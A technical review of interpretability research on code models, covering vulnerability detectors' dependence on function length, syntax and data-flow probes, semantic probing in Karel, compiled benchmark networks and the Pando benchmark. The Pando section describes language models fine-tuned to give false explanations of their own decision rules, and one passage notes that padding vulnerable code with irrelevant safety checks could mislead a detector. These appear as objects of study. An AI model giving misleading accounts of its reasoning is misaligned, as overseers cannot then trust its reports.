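Another difficulty is that real repairs usually make functions longer. Bian and colleagues measured how often a detector gives the vulnerable version of a function a higher probability of being vulnerable than the repaired one. CodeBERT, UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 each did so for less than half of the pairs in PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions with stricter labels. When the repair lengthened the function by more than 15 per cent, CodeBERT ranked only 25.8 per cent of pairs correctly.

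To find out why, they added comments without words to the vulnerable version until it was as long as the repaired one. In a function from the operating system SerenityOS, this raised CodeBERT's probability above the alarm threshold, although the flaw was still there. The comparison splits the effect of a repair into two parts. Let c⁺ and L⁺ be the content and length of the vulnerable version, c⁻ and L⁻ those of the repaired one, and s the predicted probability. Then

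$$s(c^+,L^+) - s(c^-,L^-) = \big[s(c^+,L^-) - s(c^-,L^-)\big] + \big[s(c^+,L^+) - s(c^+,L^-)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the content at equal length, and the second is the effect of length alone. In an invented example, the vulnerable version scores 0.40, the same version padded with comments scores 0.55, and the repaired version scores 0.50. The score rises by 0.10 after the repair, so the repair appears to have made the function more dangerous. The detector responded correctly to the content (0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05), but the added length had a larger effect in the opposite direction (0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15).

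A detector can do this and still score well because function length helps predict vulnerability in the data. In PrimeVul's training set, 0.27 per cent of the shortest functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38 per cent of the longest, and ranking functions by length alone gives about the same AUC as CodeBERT. Bian and colleagues' method, which separates length from content in training, raised the share of correctly ranked pairs to 59.4 per cent. The share was only 48.4 per cent for the repairs that added the most length, so the method reduces the problem but does not solve it.

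Attribution methods have difficulty showing that a detector relies on function length, because length is not a property of any single token. A faithful attribution might spread small scores across the whole function and match none of the labelled faulty lines. Deleting highlighted lines also shortens the function, so the predicted probability of a vulnerability could fall regardless of what those lines contained. Replacing them with comments of the same length would avoid this.

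### Large language models and signs of safe code

Larger models have some of the same problems. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports that fine-tuned language models distinguished vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones fairly well, but had difficulty distinguishing them from their own patched versions. Models fine-tuned without explicit reasoning very often flagged patched code as vulnerable.

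Many current models can also explain their verdict in words. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports human ratings of such explanations, with Claude Haiku 4.5 averaging 1.942 out of 2. As with ratings of attributions, a high score does not show that the model used the evidence it describes. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes models that guess the right label while citing irrelevant code, particularly when they lack context from outside the function.

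*If LLMs Would Just Look* (2024) describes an example in which a language model named the wrong line as vulnerable. Its attention was on that line rather than on the real fault in line 70. Highlighting line 70 in the input led the model to recognise the code as vulnerable. In this example, attention did not match the fault label because the model had missed the fault.

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) examined the internals of Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model that they did not fine-tune, as it classified 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from PrimeVul. They conclude that the model mainly uses "safety detectors", attention heads that respond to safe patterns such as bounds checks, and that it classifies code as vulnerable when these heads don't respond. If so, we should expect low agreement between attributions and known faulty lines, because the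 decisive evidence would be a missing check, which an attribution can't highlight.

They identified the heads with a score that compares correctly classified vulnerable and safe functions:

$$I_h = (\bar m_{\text{vul}} - \bar m_{\text{safe}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar H_{\text{safe}} - \bar H_{\text{vul}})$$

Here m̄ is the average of the head's largest attention weight, and H̄ is the head's average attention entropy, which is high when attention is spread over many tokens. The five highest-ranked heads all had negative scores, between −0.41 and −0.49, because their attention was more concentrated for safe functions than for vulnerable ones.

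Function length could produce the same result. If the vulnerable functions had 400 tokens and the safe ones 100, a head that spread its attention evenly over the whole input would score (1/400 − 1/100) + ½(ln 100 − ln 400), or −0.70. That is further from zero than the score of any head in the paper, even though this head's attention depends only on the length of the input. Bian and colleagues showed that vulnerable functions in PrimeVul tend to be longer, and Al Atiiq and colleagues do not describe matching the two groups by length.

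Their ablations show that parts of the model matter for its verdicts, but they do not support this particular mechanism. The tests used only functions that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent:

| Component disabled | Vulnerable functions still correct | Safe functions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
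| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

If a head detects safety, disabling it should make the model label safe functions as vulnerable more often. Disabling head 2 in layer 0, one of the five proposed safety detectors, mostly had the opposite effect. The paper's table doesn't include an ablation of the top-ranked head, in layer 5, or of random heads or neurons for comparison. The reported averages also imply that only about 27 per cent of the tested functions were vulnerable, although the full set was evenly split. Gemma may therefore have answered "safe" most of the time to begin with, in which case almost any damage could push it back towards that answer.

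Al Atiiq and colleagues acknowledge that one model and 472 functions are a narrow basis, and they suggest testing the heads on minimal code examples. They also suggest that an attacker could mislead the model by adding irrelevant safety checks to vulnerable code. A researcher could test this by inserting a bounds check on an unrelated variable and, as a control, an equally long comment in the same place in a separate copy. If the check lowers the predicted probability of a vulnerability and the comment does not, the model is responding to signs of safety. Disabling the supposed safety detectors should then remove the effect.

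## Probes and attention patterns checked against syntax, data flow and execution

Syntax trees are a much more reliable reference than lists of faulty lines, because a parser can produce the tree of any valid program by fixed rules. Program analysis and execution also provide references that describe what the program does. These are more demanding tests of a code model than syntax, because much of a program's syntax is visible in its brackets and keywords.

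Most studies using these references examined CodeBERT and similar models from 2020 to 2022, which are tiny by current standards. CodeBERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and represents each token with 768 numbers in every layer. GraphCodeBERT has the same design but was also trained on data-flow links between variables. The results are mostly of historical interest, although the methods would also work on newer models.

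### Recovering a whole syntax tree

A probe normally predicts a label or a number, so researchers who want it to predict a tree must first convert the tree into labels and numbers. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) does this without losing any information.

The tree for the expression `price + tax > limit` has a comparison at the top with three children: a sum, the symbol `>` and `limit`. The sum also has three children. The first step groups the second and third children of each of these two nodes under an extra, unlabelled node, so that each parent has exactly two children. A node with only one child merges with that child.

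In the second step, the researcher takes each pair of neighbouring tokens, finds the lowest node that contains both, and records its height and label:

| Neighbouring tokens | `price` and `+` | `+` and `tax` | `tax` and `>` | `>` and `limit` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Label | sum | (extra) | comparison | (extra) |

These lists are enough to rebuild the tree. The greatest height is between `tax` and `>`, so the top node splits the expression there. Within `price + tax`, the greatest height is between `price` and `+`, so the next split comes there. Deleting the extra nodes then restores the original tree. A third list handles tokens that form a node by themselves, such as `break`. Only the order of the heights matters, so the probe does not have to predict their exact values.

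The third step is the probe. It multiplies each token's state h by a matrix B, which reduces the 768 numbers to 128, and predicts the height between two neighbours from the squared distance between the results:

$$\hat d_i = \lVert B h_{i-1} - B h_i \rVert^2$$

The probe also learns one vector for each node label. It compares the difference between the two reduced states with each vector and picks the label whose vector fits best. Training adjusts B and the label vectors but does not change the network.

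Hernández López and colleagues trained probes on 20,000 functions in each of three languages and tested them on 4,000 more. A predicted node counts as correct if its type, first token and last token are all correct. The table gives the F1 score for each network's best layer.

| Network | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's token embeddings only | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
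| RoBERTa, trained on English text | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| CodeT5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The first two rows are strong baselines, and the trained networks do far better, so the probe can't build the tree from token identity alone or from what random layers do with it. But RoBERTa, which was trained on English text, achieves 82 to 86 per cent of CodeBERT's improvement over random layers. This complicates the claim that code models learn the syntax of programming languages. Much of what the probe uses may be general information about which tokens belong together, which a network can learn from ordinary prose.

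The test may even have favoured the code models. Its functions came from CodeSearchNet, which was also training data for CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, so these models had probably already seen some of the test functions. RoBERTa's training data did not include CodeSearchNet.

Hernández López and colleagues also varied the size of the reduced space from 8 to 512 dimensions. The probe did best with 64 to 128, and they conclude that the networks store syntax compactly. But the decline at larger sizes may be due to the probe's design. Training pushes the rows of B to be perpendicular and of equal length, so the probe can't shrink an irrelevant direction that it has included. As the paper explains, a nearly full-sized B only rotates the original space, and distances then reflect everything the network stores. A probe without this constraint might not get worse as the space grows.

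The study did not use a control task, although the random network serves part of the same purpose. It also did not test whether the networks use the tree for anything. A researcher could test this by removing the 128 dimensions and checking whether CodeBERT still fills in missing brackets correctly.

### Attention and the syntax tree

Attention offers a way to look for syntax without training a probe. *What Do They Capture?* takes every pair of tokens where a head's attention weight exceeds 0.3 and computes

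$$p = \frac{\text{number of these pairs that share a parent in the tree}}{\text{number of these pairs}}$$

The researchers left out pairs of adjacent tokens, since a head that always attends to the next token would otherwise score well. They used 5,000 functions and ignored heads with fewer than 100 of the remaining pairs. The best head in CodeBERT, in layer 11, scored 67.25 per cent, and the best in GraphCodeBERT scored 59 per cent.

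These figures would mean more with a baseline. If a function has 100 tokens and each shares a parent with three others that are not next to it, a random choice would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. But a head that always attended to the token two places to the right would do much better, because operands such as `price` and `tax` in `price + tax` are two places apart and share a parent. The paper's check for heads that follow position uses only the first ten tokens of each function, which in Python are mostly the function's name and parameters, so a direct comparison with fixed offsets would be more convincing.

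Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, repeated this analysis for CodeBERT but measured each token's contribution as ‖αf(x)‖, the length of the vector f(x) multiplied by the attention weight α, where f(x) is a transformed version of the token's state. In a constructed example, a head gives a weight of 0.6 to the marker at the start of the input and 0.2 to `tax`. If the lengths of f(x) are 0.1 and 1.5, the contributions are 0.06 and 0.30, so `tax` contributes five times as much as the marker despite its lower weight.

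In CodeBERT, the markers at the start and end of the input received the most attention on average but contributed less than tokens such as variable names. The attention weights at each position must sum to 1, so a head has to assign weight even when no token is useful.

Agreement with the syntax tree was usually higher with the new measure. These are the scores for the best head in several layers, on Python functions:

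| Layer | Attention weight | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 34.0% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 63.9% |
| 7 | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| 12 | 37.4% | 48.1% |

The paper gives two conflicting comparisons for layer 10. In one, the new measure scores 59.5 per cent and the plain weights score 57. In the other, the new measure scores 66.6 per cent and the plain weights score 67.8. One of these comparisons may be for layer 11, where the earlier study found its best head.

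Saad and Sharma's measure is closer to what the head passes on, so it is a better basis for an attribution. The higher agreement is harder to interpret because they rescaled the products to lie between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.3 can then select a very different number of pairs than the same threshold does on attention weights. Suppose 80 per cent of a head's strongest 100 pairs share a parent, but only 40 per cent of the next 100 do. A threshold that selects 100 pairs gives a score of 80 per cent, and one that selects 200 gives 60 per cent. Comparing the two measures at an equal number of pairs would solve this. The study also lacks a fixed-offset baseline and a network with random weights.

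*What Do They Capture?* also used attention to build whole trees without any training. The method splits a function between the two neighbouring tokens whose attention patterns differ most, then repeats this on each part. The resulting trees had an F1 score of 45.37 for CodeBERT and 51.34 for GraphCodeBERT, compared with 16.93 for random splits. The best simple rule, which always splits off the first token, scored 26.36, because syntax trees tend to branch to the right. This rule is a much fairer baseline than random splits. But each network has over 300 combinations of layer, head and distance measure to choose from, and the best of 300 in an untrained network might also beat the rule.

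The same paper trained a probe to produce distances that match the number of steps between two tokens in the tree. The rank correlation between predicted and true distances was 0.60 with token embeddings and 0.85 with CodeBERT's fifth layer. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) object in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* that tokens a few steps apart in the tree need not be closely related. In their example, a variable `a` is two steps from `b` in the same condition and four steps from another `a` in a return statement. But in CodeBERT's states, the two occurrences of `a` are 65.78 apart, while `a` and `b` are 85.45 apart.

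The objection about steps is reasonable, but the example is not evidence against the probe. Two occurrences of the same name naturally have similar states, and the probe's linear map can discard the numbers that identify the name before it measures distance. The objection about steps also applies less to AST-Probe, because its heights determine the tree exactly.

### Data flow and control flow

Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, went beyond syntax with eight tasks. They used linear probes on frozen networks and gave each task its own baseline:

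| Task | Source of the labels | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A token's place in the tree | Parser | Most common place for that token |
| Depth of the tree | Parser | Number of tokens |
| Whether a variable is declared at a given point | Analysis of variable scopes | Always "declared" |
| Data-flow link between two tokens | Data-flow graph | Most common link for those two tokens |
| A hidden variable's name | Original program | Word counts |
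| Whether a variable is the wrong one | Names swapped on purpose | Word counts |
| Whether a solution is correct | Programming contest | Word counts |
| Readability | Ratings by programmers | Word counts |

The first six tasks used a set of 10,000 Java functions. In the third, the researchers inserted a statement that prints a variable somewhere after the variable's declaration. If the program declares `y` inside a pair of braces and the new statement comes after the closing brace, the statement is an error because `y` no longer exists there. The probe reads only the network's state for the inserted name, so it can succeed only if the network has connected that name with the braces.

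All the networks beat the baselines on these six tasks, and the code models beat BERT, which was trained on English. But all were close to the baseline on correctness and readability. Masking punctuation made the probes worse on almost every task, whereas masking keywords had little effect. The networks therefore seem to rely heavily on brackets and semicolons.

*INSPECT* (2023) was less favourable to the code models. There were only 7 tasks out of 15 on which most of them did better than BERT. The paper suggests this is because its tasks test properties the networks represent less well, or because it had more data from which to select difficult examples. The advantage of training on code evidently depends on which tasks are chosen.

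GraphCodeBERT did best on data-flow links, which is not surprising because it was trained partly to predict them. As with decompilers trained on line tables, agreement with the reference is weaker evidence when the model was trained to match something close to that reference.

The linear probe for data-flow links also has a limitation that makes its results hard to interpret. It joins the states of two tokens, a and b, end to end, so its preference for a link over no link is a sum of two separate terms (plus a constant, omitted here):

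$$s(a,b) = w \cdot h_a + v \cdot h_b$$

Suppose a function computes `price` and `tax` and later uses both. The probe should find a link between the two occurrences of `price` and between the two occurrences of `tax`, but no link from `price` to `tax` or the reverse. If the subscripts number the occurrences, then

$$s(\text{price}_1,\text{price}_2) + s(\text{tax}_1,\text{tax}_2) = s(\text{price}_1,\text{tax}_2) + s(\text{tax}_1,\text{price}_2)$$

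Both scores on the left should be positive and both on the right negative, which is impossible. The linear probe therefore cannot recover even this small data-flow graph, however well the network represents it. It can still score well on average by detecting the role of each token, such as a variable that has just received a value. A three-layer probe could compare the tokens, but Troshin and Chirkova report similar results with one. This suggests that roles may explain much of the success.

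The distance between tokens could also explain the results, because real links often connect tokens that are close together, while the pairs without a link were random pairs of suitable tokens. The paper has no baseline for distance, and its main comparison does not include an untrained network or a control task. It does handle the choice of layer well, using one quarter of the data to choose the layer and reporting results on the other three quarters.

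Ma and colleagues used a more flexible probe on Java and C/C++ programs, with labels from Joern, a program analysis tool. The probe takes the states of two pieces of code and predicts whether they have one of three relationships. Control dependence means that one statement determines whether the other runs. Data dependence means that one uses a value the other computed. A control-flow link means that one can run immediately after the other.

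The probes were scored by Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. For a task with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, and errors split evenly between the two, a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to 85 per cent accuracy. Probes for syntax exceeded 0.7 in many layers. Probes on CodeBERT's states scored over 0.6 for control and data dependence, even though its training did not use dependencies. Scores for control flow were lower.

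Ma and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty with control flow and need a better understanding of how programs behave when they run. The results do not establish this, because the three tasks use different pairs of statements, and the unlinked pairs may be harder to recognise for control flow. A positional baseline for each task, such as predicting that every statement is linked to the next one in the text, would show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The study includes results for the embedding layer but no untrained network or control task, and these omissions matter more here than they would for a linear probe.

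The best layer also depends on what the probe tests for, so it makes little sense to speak of a single layer where a model stores syntax. Probes for whether two tokens belong to the same syntactic unit did best in layers 2 to 4, while probes for a token's own syntactic role improved towards layer 10 or 11. AST-Probe's best results for CodeBERT were around layers 4 and 5.

The current version of the study by Ma and colleagues includes three larger models from 2023, among them CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters and StarCoder with 15 billion. These had no great advantage over the smaller models, and dependencies were easiest to recover from their early layers. Ma and colleagues suggest that information is harder to find in larger states because those states hold more information overall, and they note that a weak probe result does not mean the information is absent. Another possible reason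 is that probes on larger states have more parameters and may need more training examples. Measuring description length, as Voita and Titov do, would help to test this. Current models are much larger still, so these results are a poor guide to what those models represent.

The same study used a t-test to check whether each attention head gives more attention to tokens related to a piece of code than to all other tokens. For control flow in the C/C++ programs, 141 of CodeBERT's 144 heads passed, as did 1,844 of StarCoder's 1,920. It is unlikely that nearly every head specialises in control flow. Position could produce the same result, because statements that run one after the other are usually next to each other in the text, and attention often favours nearby tokens.

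Ma and colleagues were surprised that largely the same heads passed for Java and for C/C++. For control flow, the overlap is about what chance would produce. 129 heads passed for Java and 141 for C/C++, so about 126 would pass for both if the two sets were unrelated, and 129 did. For control dependence, the overlap is well above chance. The counts were 65 and 93, which would give about 42 heads in common by chance, and the study found 63.

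No head in StarCoder or CodeLlama passed the test for control dependence. Ma and colleagues attribute this to left-to-right models focusing more on local context. These models also cannot attend to later tokens, so the condition of an `if` statement cannot attend to the statements it controls. Counting only the related tokens that a head could have attended to would remove the effect of this restriction.

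### Extending the probes to machine code

None of these probes covers machine code, but DWARF debug information could supply labels for one that does. DWARF can give the type of the variable that an instruction loads, and a researcher could train a probe to predict that type from a neural decompiler's state at that instruction. A probe for the variable's size would succeed with token embeddings alone, because an instruction that loads four bytes already reveals the size. Whether an integer is signed is a better test of what the network computes from context, because it often becomes clear only from a later comparison or jump.

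The researcher should compile at O0 first, since optimisation removes variables from the record, and should compare the probe with one on an untrained network. The researcher could then intervene by changing the later jump from signed to unsigned. If the probe's prediction changes, the state at the load contains information from the jump. This test works only if the network reads the whole function before it computes that state, because in a network that reads from left to right, the state at an early instruction can't depend on later ones.

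### Execution and changed meanings

A program's execution trace is a stricter reference than its dependencies because it records what happens at every step. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) tested whether a language model tracks these steps without being shown them.

They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid with obstacles. Their version has no loops or conditions, only five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 random programs. Before each program, the text shows five starting grids and the five grids that result from running it, but none of the grids in between. The trained model could write a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new sets of grids.

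Jin and Rinard recorded the model's internal states while it wrote a program, and ran the unfinished program to find where the robot was. They trained probes to predict the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. They call the geometric mean of the three accuracies "semantic content". In the second half of training, this measure rose together with the model's ability to write correct programs.

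High accuracy could still come from the probe. The model might store only the starting grids and the operations written so far, and the probe might learn to run the program. An ordinary control task would not test this well, because it would give random labels to the robot's states, and no probe could compute random labels from even a perfect record of the operations.

Jin and Rinard therefore kept the programs and the model's states as they were, but changed what the operations mean:

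| Operation in the program | "Flip" meaning | "Adversarial" meaning |
|---|---|---|
| pick up marker | pick up marker | turn right |
| put down marker | put down marker | turn left |
| turn right | turn left | move |
| turn left | turn right | turn right |
| move | move | turn left |

Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". Normally the robot ends up one square east, facing east. Under the flip meaning, it ends up one square west, facing west. Under the adversarial meaning, it moves one square north, then turns to face west.

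Next, Jin and Rinard ran the programs with the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the resulting positions and directions from the old internal states. If the model stores only a list of operations, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones. If the model already encodes the robot's position, a probe should learn the original meanings more easily. They call this a semantic probing intervention, but it changes the labels and not the model. It is a better kind of control task, and does not test whether the model uses the information.

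The table shows semantic content for the robot's state after the last operation the model had written. For the results in the lower half, Jin and Rinard replaced the resulting grids with empty ones and made the model follow the original program.

| Information given to the model | Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting and resulting grids | Linear | 64.4 | 59.9 | 54.8 |
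| | One hidden layer | 83.6 | 81.6 | 73.4 |
| | Two hidden layers | 85.6 | 83.9 | 82.5 |
| Starting grids only | Linear | 60.5 | 59.8 | 51.5 |
| | One hidden layer | 79.8 | 79.5 | 64.7 |
| | Two hidden layers | 82.5 | 82.4 | 77.7 |

The original meaning was always easiest for the probes to learn, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents the meaning of programs. The control also worked early in training, when the model at one point wrote the same program of nine "pick up marker" operations regardless of the grids. Semantic content looked high because a probe could easily learn that program's effects. But the probes did equally well with the flip meaning, which correctly indicated that the model had contributed nothing.

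The adversarial comparison is less fair than it seems, because the new meanings are harder to follow. Normally, two of the five operations turn the robot, and two leave its position and direction unchanged. Under the adversarial meaning, four operations turn it and none leaves it unchanged. A probe that had to run the program from a list of operations would therefore make more mistakes about direction. When the model had only the starting grids, most of the loss was in direction. After two operations, the linear probe lost 25.35 points on direction, 3.58 on position and 0.97 on obstacles.

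The flip meaning is as hard to follow as the original, since it is a mirror image of it. The gap for the flip meaning was 1.7 to 4.5 points with the resulting grids and at most 0.7 points without them. The resulting grids show where the robot ends up under the original meaning, and the model's states may simply pass this on to the probe. Jin and Rinard point out that a probe can often obtain the flipped state by reflecting the original one, so a small gap does not show that the model lacks the original. They also note that the model was never trained on empty result grids, so it may have tracked the robot less well without the results. Both points are fair, but they leave the test too easy with the grids and too hard without them.

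A better set of alternatives would shuffle the five meanings among the five operations. Each shuffle would still have one move, two turns and two operations that don't affect the robot's position or direction, so the shuffles should be about equally hard if the programs contain the five operations equally often. There are 120 arrangements, but swapping the two marker operations makes no difference to the probe, so 60 are distinct. If the original ranked first among them, the p-value would be 1/60, or about 0.017. The experiment should leave out the resulting grids and use a model trained on some examples without them.

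Jin and Rinard also tested whether the model was recalling states it had seen in training. Every training program had at least six operations, so the text never showed the robot's state after any of the first five. The best probe still identified the robot's direction with 87 to 89 per cent accuracy at those early steps, compared with 75 per cent after eight operations, so simple recall can't explain the results. The probes also predicted states that would result from operations the model had not yet written. Two operations ahead, the best probe scored 77.3 per cent, slightly above the 75.6 per cent from assuming the robot's current state would not change.

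Jin and Rinard's study tested more carefully than any other discussed here whether the probe computed the robot's state itself instead of reading it from the model, though the answer is not conclusive. The study did not test whether the model uses that state. A researcher could edit the model's representation of the state so that the probe reads "facing west" instead of "facing east", then check whether the model writes the turns that a robot facing west would need. Jin and Rinard mention an earlier study that did this with a model of the board game Othello, and the model's later moves were consistent with the edited board. For current models that write programs with loops, functions and libraries, the trace would also have to include many variables, and the result for five operations gives little reason to expect probing to succeed or fail.

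### Whether a program is correct

Running tests on a program gives another reference, a verdict on whether the program works. Troshin and Chirkova's seventh task uses verdicts from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They collected 550 accepted and 384 rejected Python solutions to one problem, which is equivalent to checking whether every character in a string has an equal neighbour. They then trained a probe to classify each solution as accepted or rejected, using the average of all its token states as input.

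According to *INSPECT*, some code models exceeded 75 per cent accuracy on this task, compared with 59 per cent for always answering "accepted". But a classifier that only counts words did almost as well. People who misunderstand a problem tend to write different kinds of program from those who solve it, so word counts can predict the verdict without any understanding of the program. With a few hundred test solutions, an advantage of two or three points over word counts could also be due to chance.

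Troshin and Chirkova conclude that the models lack a deeper semantic understanding of code. The baseline supports the narrower claim that these averaged states contain little more information about correctness than the words do. A solution may fail because of one wrong comparison operator among 300 tokens, and averaging gives that token a weight of 1/300. Separate probes on the tokens near the error might do better.

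Using many problems would make the task more realistic but would introduce another shortcut. Suppose programmers solve an easy problem 90 per cent of the time and a hard one 30 per cent of the time. A probe that only recognised the problem would predict "correct" for every solution to the first and "incorrect" for every solution to the second, and would be right 80 per cent of the time if the problems had equal numbers of solutions. Researchers should compare correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, and test the probe on problems absent from its training data. A probe that failed on new problems would probably have learned about the training problems rather than about correctness.

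Small edits would be a stricter test. Changing `<` to `<=` in a working program can make it fail while barely changing its length, style and vocabulary. For comparison, the researcher would make an equally small edit that does not affect the result, such as swapping the two sides of an integer addition, and rerun the tests to confirm that only the first edit breaks the program. If the probe's output changes only for the harmful edits, the probe is detecting something closer to correctness than word counts. It might still have learned only that `<=` is often a mistake, so the test should also include programs where changing `<` to `<=` fixes an error.

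## Models and inputs whose relevant parts are known by design

When an attribution disagrees with a compiler's record, either the model or the method could be responsible, because the record does not show what the model relies on. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by controlling what the model relies on. They can build a network that carries out a known program, fine-tune a model to follow a chosen rule, or add material to the input that leaves the output unchanged. These networks and inputs are less like the ones people want explained, so researchers still need compiler references as well.

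### Programs built into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One example program computes, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each letter as x or not, then averages the marks up to the current position.

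Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the operations and their dependencies.
2. It works out which values each operation can produce.
3. It turns each operation into a component. Operations on a single position become small feed-forward networks, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads.
4. It assigns the components to layers, so that each value is ready before another component needs it.
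5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the network's internal state.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The network for the example has 14 numbers per token, of which 12 encode the input and two hold the program's variables. One feed-forward layer and one attention head do all the computation, and the other two layers do nothing. A researcher can therefore check whether a method that claims to find the important components picks exactly those two. Probes are harder to check this way, because a probe for "this letter is x" could read the letter from the input before the feed-forward layer computes the mark.

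Compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and that each of its features has its own dimensions, whereas features in trained networks are thought to share them. They instead train an ordinary transformer to follow the program. They assign each operation to a component, then swap internal values between two inputs during training. For the letter-counting program, they might run the network on "aaaa" but replace the marks with those from "xxxx". The program gives 1 at every position after this swap, so training penalises the network for any other output.

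Swapping only the assigned components leaves a gap. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds the outputs of three components, which are 3x + 2, x and −x. Only the first is assigned to the program. The network passes every swap of that component, because the other two always cancel. But swapping the second component alone changes the output, so it is not irrelevant. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap unassigned components and penalise any change in the output. The full training loss is

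$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{assigned}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unassigned}}$$

where the first term covers ordinary runs, the other two cover the two kinds of swap, and w is between 0.4 and 10 depending on the task. They trained the networks until they passed every swap on validation data.

The benchmark has 86 small transformers, and Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare methods that search for the connections a network uses. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did better than every other method except edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which was statistically indistinguishable from it. Without integrated gradients, edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an intervention from a gradient, did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because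 training had removed every error.

That explanation raises the possibility that attribution patching fails only on networks trained to perfection. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found a similar failure in networks trained in the usual way. Attribution patching predicts the effect of replacing a component's activity a with its average ā as

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a L \cdot (\bar{a} - a)$$

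where L is the loss. Like gradient times input, this fails where the gradient is flat. Near a minimum of the loss the gradient is close to zero, even if replacing the component would raise the loss considerably.

McCann trained five copies of a two-layer transformer to check nested brackets and compared the predicted and measured effects of ten components in each. The correlations were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59. McCann describes the predictions as anti-correlated with the measurements in three of the five networks. With ten components, however, a correlation must have an absolute value of about 0.63 to differ from zero at the 0.05 level, and the average of the five is −0.07. The results are better evidence that the predictions were useless than that they were reliably backwards. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, the correlation across only six components was 0.05.

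Integrated gradients had correlations above 0.99 in the bracket networks and 0.98 in Pythia-70m. As McCann acknowledges, these correlations are high by construction. Completeness guarantees that the attributions add up to the effect of replacing the component with its average, so the comparison only checks that the attributions were computed correctly. The InterpBench result is better evidence for integrated gradients, because Gupta and colleagues compared the method with circuits they had specified beforehand.

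Even in InterpBench, which components appear to matter depends on how one intervenes. Components outside the circuit had no effect when the researchers replaced their activity with its average, but some had an effect when the researchers replaced it with zero. Training had stopped these components from responding to changes in the input, but they could still add a constant that the network needed.

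### Decision rules planted by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can plant a known rule in a larger model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained the language model Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no about descriptions with ten fields, such as a car's price, colour and mileage. A random decision tree that tested one to four of the fields determined the correct answer. For example, whether a request violates a policy might depend on the oversight level, whether logging is on, and whether a risk estimate exceeds 70. The team trained 720 models on 100,000 examples each and kept only those with over 95 per cent accuracy.

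One third of the models learned to give only the answer. Another third also learned to explain the true rule, and the rest learned to give a false explanation that cited unrelated fields. These differences matter because an interpretability method adds little if the model correctly explains its rule when asked.

An agent built from two other language models then tried to predict each model's decisions. It received ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one interpretability method for those inputs. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from these, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the remaining 90 inputs. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with 90 per cent margins of error of about 2 points.

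| Extra information for the agent | Model gives no explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
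| Vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

RelP is a gradient-like method that uses modified rules to pass relevance backwards through the network. The logit lens converts internal states into scores for output words, and sparse autoencoders split these states into features that people can try to label. Circuit tracing follows how such features influence one another.

Only the two gradient-based methods improved predictions consistently. RelP added 4.7 points for models that gave no explanation and 3.7 for those that gave a false one. Asking the model worked best when its explanation was true. The benefit also depended on the difficulty of the rule. For models without explanations, the agent scored 94.4 per cent on one-field rules without help, but no method in the table exceeded 61 per cent on four-field rules. With three example inputs instead of ten, RelP's advantage grew to about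 10 points for models with no explanation or a false one.

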